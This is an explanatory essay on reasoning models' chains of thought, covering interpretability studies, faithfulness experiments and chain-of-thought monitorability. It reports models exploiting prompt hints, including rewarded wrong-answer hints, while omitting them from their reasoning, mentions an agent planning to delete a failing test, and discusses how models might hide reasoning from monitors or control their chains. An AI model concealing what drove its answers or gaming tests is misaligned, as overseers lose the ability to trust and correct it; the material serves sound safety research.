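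OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. It acknowledged that hiding the chain had disadvantages, and it taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the chain in its answer. A summary can omit a mistaken step or hide a gap in the reasoning, and a reader who finds a mistake in the summary can't tell whether the original contained it too. In May 2025, Anthropic began summarising Claude 4's long chains, and Google replaced Gemini 2.5's raw chains with summaries.

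Anyone who runs a model with published weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, can read the complete chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the weights of o1 or o3, or a full account of how it trained them. Users also may not know whether a service's answer was the model's only attempt or the best of several, because both look the same on the screen.

### Getting the same answer twice

Secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce. Hariri and colleagues distinguish exact replay, in which a rerun produces the same texts and scores, from distributional reproducibility, in which the texts may differ but the overall result, such as accuracy, is statistically compatible with the original.

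Reproducing a model's output exactly requires the same prompt, random numbers, software, hardware, number formats and grouping of requests. The last four matter because computers round numbers, which can make a total depend on the order of additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it goes from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. The order of additions inside a network can depend on the chip and on which other requests it is processing, so the same prompt can give slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model writes, even if it always picks the most probable token, and everything after it may then change too.

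Distributional reproducibility needs less control over the machine than replay does, but more runs. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, the scores of two runs typically differ by about seven points by chance alone. Hariri and colleagues ask researchers to state which sources of randomness their margins of error include. Fixing the random numbers helps researchers replay a run but does not show how much results vary between runs.

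People who use a model through a company's interface usually can't ensure either kind, because they don't control the chips or how requests are grouped. If the company changes the model or its settings between two runs, the answers come from different distributions, and users may not know.

### Open weights and unlabelled numbers

Researchers who run an open model themselves can record everything it computes. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on R1's chains, has 28 layers, and each layer produces 3,584 numbers, called activations, for every token. A chain of 10,000 tokens therefore yields about a billion activations, with no indication of what any of them means.

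Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and activations. Most of its methods need access to both, so researchers outside OpenAI can't apply them to o1 or o3. The studies below all use open models, most with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

### Which sentences change the answer

One useful method needs only the text, along with the ability to restart the model partway through a chain. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence in a chain affects the final answer. They cut the chain just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in. They ignored continuations that began with a sentence similar in meaning to the original. The result is a single number for each sentence,

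D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)),

where p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the sentence, q(a) is the share with it, and the sum runs over all answers. If 40% of continuations are right without the sentence and 90% with it, and all the wrong ones agree, D is 0.75. If the sentence makes no difference, D is 0.

Bogdan and colleagues chose ten mathematics questions that the model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. For each question, they took one reasoning chain that led to a correct answer and one that led to a wrong answer. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, influenced the answer more than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

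One question was how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, at four bits for each of the five digits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and its chance of reaching the right answer rose sharply. It then got 419,430, worked out that this takes 19 bits, noted the conflict with its first answer and eventually explained it.

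Earlier studies often stopped the model after a sentence and forced it to answer immediately. By that measure, calculations seem most important. Sentence 13 seems to contribute nothing, because the model has not yet done the conversion that the sentence starts.

Bogdan and colleagues also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, again mostly those that plan, express doubt or check. Turning these heads off lowered accuracy more than turning off random ones. But the attention a sentence received from these heads correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences. Resampling can also miss a sentence that matters, because removing it doesn't change the answer if another sentence would have led to the same one.

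Experiments on the reasoning text show that an answer depends on a particular sentence, but not how the network uses that sentence. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) used artificial lookup puzzles to compare editing a step's text with replacing only the activations at that step. Editing the text changed Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases, and replacing the activations did so in 76.9%.

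### Probes for right and wrong answers

A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations at one token and returns a probability, for instance that the answer the model has just written is right. The simplest kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six open reasoning models to predict whether the models' intermediate answers were right. They split each reasoning chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another language model label the intermediate answer in each part as right or wrong. Each probe received the last-layer activations at the end of each part. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a random right answer gets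 a higher score than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUC was 0.84 on the MATH benchmark but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on school mathematics scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, hardly better than guessing.

Zhang and colleagues then used a probe to end the reasoning as soon as the probe's score was high enough. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models have information about whether their answers are right but do not use it efficiently.

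The probes show that something in the activations correlates with correctness, but it may not be a judgement of the reasoning. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) points out that the MATH benchmark was public before the models were trained, so a probe may partly detect memorised answers. It also criticises probing only the last layer.

More reasoning can make it harder to extract information about whether a model will succeed from its activations. The probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predict success from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b at high effort, a simple probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a more flexible one 0.76, which suggests that some of the information was still there in a more complicated form. But when the probes predicted the model's success rate instead of a single success or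 failure, the flexible probe's performance fell more at high effort than the simple one's.

### Do reasoning features exist?

Researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can train a probe. A sparse autoencoder searches for recurring patterns without being told what they are. It takes a list of activations h and describes it with a few active "features" from a large dictionary. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) gives the standard form, which can be written as

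z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. The vector z lists how active each feature is, and ĥ approximates h using the active features. Training rewards accurate approximation and penalises using many features at once. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give the feature a name such as "backtracking".

These names can be misleading. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested supposed reasoning features in 22 combinations of model, layer and data set. For each combination, they selected the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated a feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination.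 For the rest, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not, so no feature passed all the tests.

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose the activations during reasoning consist of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a variable part spread over m directions, because the same argument can take many forms. With a sparsity penalty λ and a variable part of size b, the share of the variable part that survives in z is on average at most

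√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√m/(2b).

If λ/b is 0.5, this limit is 48% for 16 directions and less than 0.01% for 256. The cue lies in a single direction, so it survives much more easily. A feature can therefore distinguish reasoning from other text very well while representing little more than a word. The calculation assumes an idealised autoencoder, and Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their tests, not as a description of real training. Their result also concerns only single features, so it doesn't settle whether combinations of features represent reasoning.

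Turning features off can also have side effects. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active features of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B disrupted the formatting of its mathematics and answers. When the model was reasoning, suppressing them also made its responses longer and less informative.

### Why a model writes "Wait"

An attribution graph is an attempt to trace how a model arrived at a particular token from a given prompt. Weighted arrows connect the prompt's tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. To build one, researchers usually replace each layer's feed-forward network with a transcoder, a network that imitates it using a few active features at a time. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives an arrow's weight as the activity of the source feature times its influence on the target, so a feature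 with activity 2 and influence 0.3 contributes 0.6. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) draws a separate graph for each step of a chain.

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, used such graphs to study how training on R1's chains had changed R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They kept the base model's feed-forward networks and trained transcoders to supply only the difference between those networks' outputs and the reasoning model's. A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 of the transcoders' about 229,000 features, and classed 8.6% as related to reasoning, 37% as technical content and about 48% as ordinary language. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that the training added more subject knowledge than reasoning mechanisms.

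They then examined a case in which the model had correctly solved a problem from the 2025 AIME. After about 1,100 tokens, it stated that the answer was 70, and its most probable next token was "Wait". In the graph, this prediction came mainly from features that promote hesitation words and features that respond to fixed formatting marks in the prompt. Neither the number 70 nor any feature that seemed to check the answer or register doubt contributed meaningfully. So "Wait" does not seem to have been a reaction to a suspected mistake in this case.

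Hu and colleagues found 5,623 features of these two types, or 2.4% of the whole set. Removing them cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and the average answer length from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks but fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME. Adding only these features to a version of the model that almost never hesitated made it write "wait" 8.2 times per 1,000 tokens. Suppressing them in the original reasoning model also shortened its answers, but slightly lowered its accuracy.

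This is strong evidence about where the hesitation comes from in this model. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning chains, so it may have picked up the word without whatever caused the larger model to use it. Hesitation in a model trained by reinforcement learning might have different causes.

### Steering a base model into reasoning

Activation steering changes a model's behaviour while it writes. Researchers add a vector (a list of numbers) to the activations at a chosen layer and see how the text changes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) applied this to behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty, which are much more common in reasoning models than in ordinary ones.

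Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used steering to ask what reasoning models learn in training. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models:

1. A very small sparse autoencoder, with 5 to 15 features, sorted the reasoning model's sentences into types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
2. For each type, they trained a vector that produces the behaviour in the base model.
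3. They ran both models side by side. Where the two agreed on the next token, the system used it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and the steered base model wrote the token.

The table shows GSM8K accuracy for three reasoning models built on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and each reasoning model steering closed.

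| Reasoning model | Training | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitating R1's chains | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

Across all model sizes and three mathematics tests, steering closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for those trained by imitation. In the reinforcement learning group, steering affected only 5% to 12% of tokens. Choosing the type of behaviour at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two models tested, and random vectors made the base model worse.

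Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours that its base model already has, whereas imitation adds new ones. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that only distillation extended the range of problems a model could solve. The evidence is limited, however, because the steered model still depends on the reasoning model to determine where and how to intervene. Answers were also limited to 2,048 tokens, far shorter than many chains of thought. The poor results for imitation could also mean that the method failed to find the right vectors.

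### How much these explanations cover

All of these explanations are partial. Hu and colleagues' transcoders typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that reasoning training had added, and their next-token predictions differed from the real model's about one time in ten. The transcoders describe changes in the feed-forward networks but not in attention. Attribution graphs explain a simplified replacement for the model. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes that the replacement keeps attention frozen, so the graph shows what information passed between tokens but not why the attention heads selected that information.

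Each graph also covers only one prompt, and usually one token, so a chain of 10,000 tokens would need 10,000 graphs. Features can depend on chance. When researchers train two large sparse autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, only about 30% of the features match, according to earlier work that Venhoff and colleagues cite.

None of these methods can prove how a model will behave on every input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A probe that was right on every prompt tested could fail on the next, and removing a set of features shows their effect only on the questions researchers tried.

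Interpretability researchers have nevertheless made progress. They now make predictions and test them by intervening in the model, rather than only giving features plausible names. Hu and colleagues' explanation of hesitation survived such a test in the original network. When Venhoff and colleagues retrained their small autoencoder, it found matching features 93% of the time, and for one model 14 of its 15 categories matched labels written by people. Ma and colleagues' negative result is also progress, because it gives researchers a way to discard false explanations. "Black box" is therefore too strong a term for open models. Researchers can explain some behaviours quite well, but they cannot explain from beginning to end why a model reached a particular answer to a hard question.

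### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

Some models do part of their reasoning without producing text, by feeding lists of numbers back into the network instead of the tokens of an ordinary chain of thought. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while a list of 3,584 16-bit numbers can hold more than 57,000 bits.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) analyses two designs that feed such lists back into the model instead of tokens. Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") uses the final list for the latest position as the next input. A looped transformer feeds the lists for all positions through the same layers again. Both designs can repeat this many times before the model writes a word.

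A vector has the advantage that it can hold several intermediate results at once. Suppose a task is to combine 1,024 true-or-false values in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one value is left. This takes 1,023 operations, but only ten rounds if all the operations in a round happen together. Xu and Sato prove that a chain of thought can carry out such a calculation with a number of tokens proportional to the number of operations, while vectors need only a number of steps proportional to the number of rounds. But the network that uses vectors has to grow with the size of the calculation.

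They also prove a limit on chains of thought. TC^k is the class of problems solvable by circuits like those of TC0 but with depth that can grow as (log n)^k. With about (log n)^k steps, reasoning in vectors solves exactly the problems in TC^k, while a chain of thought with as many tokens stays within TC^(k−1). This is because log n tokens add almost no computational power to a single pass, so a circuit of constant depth can replace each block of log n tokens. Reasoning in vectors is therefore strictly more powerful for the same number of steps if TC^(k−1) is smaller than TC^k, which nobody has proved.

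Text has an advantage when randomness helps. A model that picks tokens at random can run a randomised algorithm in its chain of thought, but the vector designs that Xu and Sato study make no random choices until they produce an output token. This matters for some counting problems, such as estimating how many settings of a row of switches satisfy at least one of several conditions. A randomised algorithm can produce an estimate f̂ of the true number f such that

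Pr[(1 − ε)f ≤ f̂ ≤ (1 + ε)f] ≥ 1 − δ,

in a time that grows only polynomially with the input length, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Nobody knows an equally efficient method without randomness for this problem. If some problems of this general kind really do need randomness, a chain of thought of polynomial length can handle counting tasks that the same number of vector steps cannot.

In experiments with small transformers, looping needed far fewer steps. The table shows the accuracy on four tasks.

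| Task | 8 loops | 8 tokens of reasoning | 64 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining 64 moves, as in the shuffled cups | 100% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Finding whether a route exists | 99.0% | 81.0% | 100% |
| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.7% | 47.3% | 82.5% |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 90.7% | 76.5% | 94.8% |

A loop takes more arithmetic than generating a token because it recomputes every position. But Xu and Sato argue that the two take about the same time, since current chips handle such parallel work efficiently.

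When a model reasons in vectors, it produces no text for those steps that a developer could hide or summarise, or that a researcher could resample sentence by sentence. Such a model may still write down some of its steps, as the original Coconut could alternate between words and vectors. Researchers can still apply probes and sparse autoencoders to the vectors, but they would have no written steps to suggest what the numbers mean. The monitoring that OpenAI had in mind when it hid o1's chain of thought would not work on vector steps either, because it requires reasoning written in words.

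## Whether the written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A model's written reasoning may not describe what produced its answer. Suppose a model has to find how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. At first, it subtracts the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5 from 100 and answers 30, which is wrong because it has subtracted the ten multiples of 10 twice. Someone then adds a line to the prompt that gives the answer as 40. Now the model writes that 50 + 20 − 10 = 60 numbers are divisible by 2 or 5, which leaves 40. Every step is correct, but the written reasoning never mentions the added line.

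A researcher can test whether the line mattered by changing it to 45. If the model then answers 45 and writes a derivation that leads to 45, it is taking its answers from the line and fitting the derivations to them.

### Faithful, correct, readable and useful

The derivation of 40 is correct and easy to read, but it isn't faithful, because it leaves out what produced the answer. If the model had written that it was using the 40 given in the prompt, its reasoning would have been faithful even if the calculation that followed was wrong, because a reader would know where the answer came from.

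Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is about to cause harm. A chain of thought that omits most of the computation may still reveal that a programming agent plans to delete a failing test, which may be all an overseer needs to know. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chains can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than watching only actions and outputs.

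Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness separately from correctness. For each step in a chain, they identify a smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to justify it. They then calculate how much the earlier steps help to predict this one, and divide the total into D₂, the part that comes from the justifying steps, and D₁, the part that comes from anything else. The unfaithful share of the chain is

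D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

A step that sums two subtotals adds nothing to D₁ if the model's prediction of that step depends only on those subtotals. D₁ rises if the prediction also depends on a guess that the model abandoned three lines earlier.

On mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts, the model's predictions were consistently more uncertain when the unfaithful share was larger. The share was only weakly or inconsistently related to correct answers, so a high test score is poor evidence that a model's chains are faithful. The measure takes the prompt as given and covers only dependence between steps, so it would not detect a model's use of a line in the prompt, which requires a different kind of test.

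### Slipping the model a hint

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that language models could be swayed by a misleading feature of the prompt and then justify their answers without mentioning it. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, for the same behavior.

The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated answer A, or invented metadata that included an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. When a model used a hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

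Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%, averaged over the different kinds of hint. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access message, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The unfaithful chains were substantially longer on average than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Harder questions seemed to make the models less likely to mention the hint.

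Anthropic expected that a model would disclose hints more often if it learned to rely more on its chain of thought. It trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on difficult mathematics and programming problems, rewarding correct answers. The disclosure rate at first rose by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. The training rewarded a correct answer equally whether or not the chain of thought mentioned a hint, so it did not directly favour disclosure.

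In a further experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers and the training rewarded those answers. Claude learned to exploit the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test settings it mentioned them in its chain of thought less than 2% of the time. In one example, the question was which of four things increases cancer risk, and the hint pointed to fish. Claude wrote a long argument for fish without mentioning the hint.

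These rates are not general measures of the two models' faithfulness, because the scenarios were artificial, all the questions were multiple choice, and the models could answer them without a chain of thought, as Anthropic acknowledges. The rates also depend on which model judges the chains. When researchers repeated the test in 2026, they could not reproduce the figures for R1, and a newer language model rated the same chains considerably more faithful than an older one did. The experiment still shows that a long, plausible chain can omit what decided the answer.

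### When the answer stops changing

Another way to study faithfulness is to ask whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. In an early test from 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or altered them, then checked whether the answer changed.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut each chain after every sentence and made the model answer immediately. If p_i is the model's confidence in its preferred answer after i sentences, the commitment boundary is the sentence at which

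p_i − p_(i−1)

is largest. Suppose the confidence is 0.20 without a chain, and then 0.22, 0.25, 0.91 and 0.93 after each of four sentences. The third sentence raises it by 0.66, so the boundary is there.

They ran this test on gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, using two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and the science questions of GPQA Diamond. They excluded questions that a model answered correctly without a chain of thought. In gpt-oss-20b's chains for the MATH-500 problems, the largest jump in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to emerge suddenly. This happened after 43% to 68% of the chain for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark, and after only 13% to 23% for Gemma. After that point, the models often wrote about doubts and rechecked their work, but the answer hardly ever changed.

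A probe could recognise when the answer had settled. Stopping there shortened the chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

The researchers also changed selected numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains for the 2025 AIME, each by between 1 and 5. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changes before the boundary | Changes after it |
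|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The later text has some influence, since changing half its numbers altered 28% of the answers. The comparison also somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers tested the early part by removing everything after the boundary, which left the model no later text to help it recover.

Scalena and colleagues call the steps after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. These steps can still be genuine checks, just as someone who checks a sum and finds no mistake keeps the same answer. But the answer is usually already settled by this part of the chain, even when the steps contain doubts about it.

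The text before the boundary is more revealing. In many chains, the model would at first have given a different answer, with an average confidence of 0.69. Separate attempts at the same problem often passed through the same provisional answers.

However, the boundary found by forcing an immediate answer can come later than the decisive step, because an answer may become available only well after the step that led to it. Bogdan and colleagues' example of the number 66666 shows this.

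### Changing a step and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step in a chain of reasoning that had led to a right answer, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Suppose the question involves 3 boxes of 4 pens, and the researchers change the 3 in the model's chain to a 7. The model can then do one of three things. It may continue with 12 pens without mentioning the change, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It may point out that the question has 3 boxes and correct the step. Or it may propagate the error, continuing with 28 pens and getting the wrong answer.

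The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model without special training in reasoning, on school mathematics (GSM8K), broad knowledge (MMLU) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). It covers about 21,000 continuations.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without changes | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
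| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is the most reliable. Another language model sorted the continuations, and the wording of its instructions strongly affected how it divided the recoveries between bypass and self-correction, but not whether it classified an error as propagated. Two people who independently labelled 500 continuations also agreed in every case on whether the error had propagated.

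The harder the benchmark was for the model, the more often a changed step changed the answer. This may partly have reflected the type of change, because Jia and Mu had altered numbers and operations in the school problems but inserted false statements in the others. When they swapped the two types, difficulty still mattered far more than the type of change. False statements changed the answer in only 6.5% of the school problems, while altered numbers changed it in 64.5% of the multi-step arithmetic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

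This suggests that the written steps matter more when the model can't easily find the answer without them. But a model may also follow a false step because it fails to detect the error. Among the MMLU subjects, errors propagated in 7.5% of cases for high school psychology and 53.7% for global facts. A model that can't reliably recall a fact may accept a wrong version of it, whether or not it needs the chain to reason.

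The gradient also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on R1's reasoning chains, errors propagated less overall and difficulty had less effect. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that an even smaller model in the same family nearly always recovered from a planted false correction.

A model can react to a changed step just because it rereads the text and finds an inconsistency. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane avoided this by replacing the activations at a step and leaving the words alone. Their puzzles required the model to look up two to six facts in a row, using each result for the next lookup. For Qwen3-4B, the replacement changed the answer to the predicted one in 75% to 79% of cases at every puzzle length. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate fell from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six, so greater difficulty doesn't make the written steps more influential in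 every model. Editing the text also overstated the steps' influence most on the shortest puzzles, by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, compared with 7 on the longest.

### Steps that look important

An overseer who reads a chain of thought without running experiments has to judge from the words which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. In one chain about a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and would check again. Later it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first did not change the model's chance of reaching its final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it led the model to a sign error.

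They measure the importance of a step a, which follows the text s, as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability of reaching the final answer when the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability when it continues from s with the step included. For the remark about point A, this comes to 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42. They estimated these probabilities by letting the model continue 50 times from each step, mostly with small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems.

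Language models that judged the steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but were far less accurate than noise in the measurements would have allowed. Training a model specifically for the task helped a great deal with reasoning chains that ended in wrong answers. For chains that ended in right answers, even the trained model found only a small part of what it could in principle have found.

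Harder mathematics problems nearly always had at least one step that changed the outcome substantially, while easier ones often had none. Du and colleagues also found that 61% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses were likely to succeed from the first step onwards with thinking mode on, compared with 24% with it off. They conclude that these problems are effectively solved before the response begins.

That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. A high probability of success at the start means that the model reliably reaches the answer, but it may do so by writing out the same necessary calculation every time. A model that always multiplies two thirty-digit numbers correctly by writing out the steps would have a success rate of 100% from the first step to the last. No step would raise that rate, so all the steps would count as unimportant by this measure, even though the model might be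 unable to answer without them.

### Why some reasoning has to appear in the text

The multiplication example is the basis of the main argument for trusting chains of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that a sufficiently long sequence of reasoning steps has to pass through the text. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another.
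2. Some tasks need more successive steps than that.
3. In an ordinary transformer, only the token just chosen gets from the top layer back to the bottom.
4. For those tasks, the model must therefore write intermediate results into the text and use them later.

The limit on layers follows from the network's design, and the earlier results on TC0 suggest that it rules out some tasks entirely. The hint experiment doesn't contradict the argument, because copying an answer from the prompt takes very few steps. The argument's scope depends on which tasks exceed the limit, whether the token really is the only way for later layers to pass information back to earlier ones, and what the necessary text contains.

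*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, tested how well 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), do on 43 benchmarks without a chain of thought, meaning without writing any reasoning before they answer. For each model, the study estimated how long a person would take to do the tasks that the model solves half the time. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes. By another measure, these were tasks for which o3-mini needed at least 1,500 reasoning tokens.

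The time has doubled about every 373 days, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% range 167 to 691 days). If the trend continues, it would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra, which came out later in 2026, is well above the trend in mathematics, although its training data may have included some of the test questions.

Ward and colleagues estimate how much a model could do without writing anything down, and better ways of drawing out that ability could raise their figures. They don't claim that current models conceal their reasoning. Three minutes of human thought may be enough for a single decision, such as whether to comply with an instruction, but in their view probably isn't enough for complex long-term planning. Some tasks still require written reasoning, but fewer do as models improve.

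OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identifies one likely cause in pretraining. It found that models reason better without a chain when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of n tokens, it is

exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every such probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8. Lowering it is the main aim of pretraining, so developers can't easily avoid this effect. A post on the forum LessWrong by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers evidence for the same link from several sources. Much of this evidence is correlational, and models with lower perplexity usually differ in other ways too.

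Some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought, according to OpenAI. Looped transformers, which run their layers several times before producing a token, can perform more sequential steps without writing anything. They also weaken the claim that only a token can return to the first layer. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses such a design. OpenAI has attributed Astra's lower monitorability to its greater ability, not to its architecture.

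Even when a model has to write out steps, the argument covers only the results the model needs for later steps. A model doing a long calculation must write down partial results, but it doesn't have to state why it chose the method or which line in the prompt led it to its answer. The chain may also contain a lot of text the model doesn't need, such as the steps after the commitment boundary. So the argument shows that the text contains some of the important information, but not that the text is complete or that a reader can identify the important parts.

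People may not be able to understand the information in a model's written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give tokens entirely different meanings from their ordinary ones. Jiang and colleagues describe an extreme theoretical case, a transformer construction in which the number of filler tokens encodes a string, so reading the tokens as words would reveal nothing.

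Reasoning models first learn from ordinary human text, and Korbak and colleagues expect this to keep their reasoning close to normal language in practice. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which shows that reinforcement learning can move a model somewhat away from normal usage, though people could still read both languages. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text.

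### How well models control what they write

A chain of thought is less trustworthy if the model can shape it at will. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this ability, which it calls controllability. The researchers took problems from five established benchmarks and added instructions about the chain itself, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. They ran the resulting set of more than 13,000 tasks on 13 reasoning models.

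The models rarely followed instructions about their reasoning, scoring between 0.1% and 15.4%, though they followed instructions about their visible answers much better. One type of task requires the model to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with such instructions 5% of the time. Models often noted in the chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

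Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and longer reasoning reduced it. In a small open model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised it only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at that time, but said it didn't know why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

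Controllability rose in OpenAI's own models. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase controllability. This doesn't contradict the result for the small mathematics model, because the effect may depend on what the training rewards and what data the developer uses. But developers can't rely on more reinforcement learning to keep controllability low.

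Google's models may have been an exception all along. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of short posts, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any model current in late 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test did not exist yet.

Controllability is only a proxy for the ability to conceal reasoning, because avoiding a word on request is a different task from hiding a motive, and a model may be better at one than the other. A low controllability score also doesn't mean a chain is faithful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains left out most of the hints even though nobody had asked the model to conceal them.

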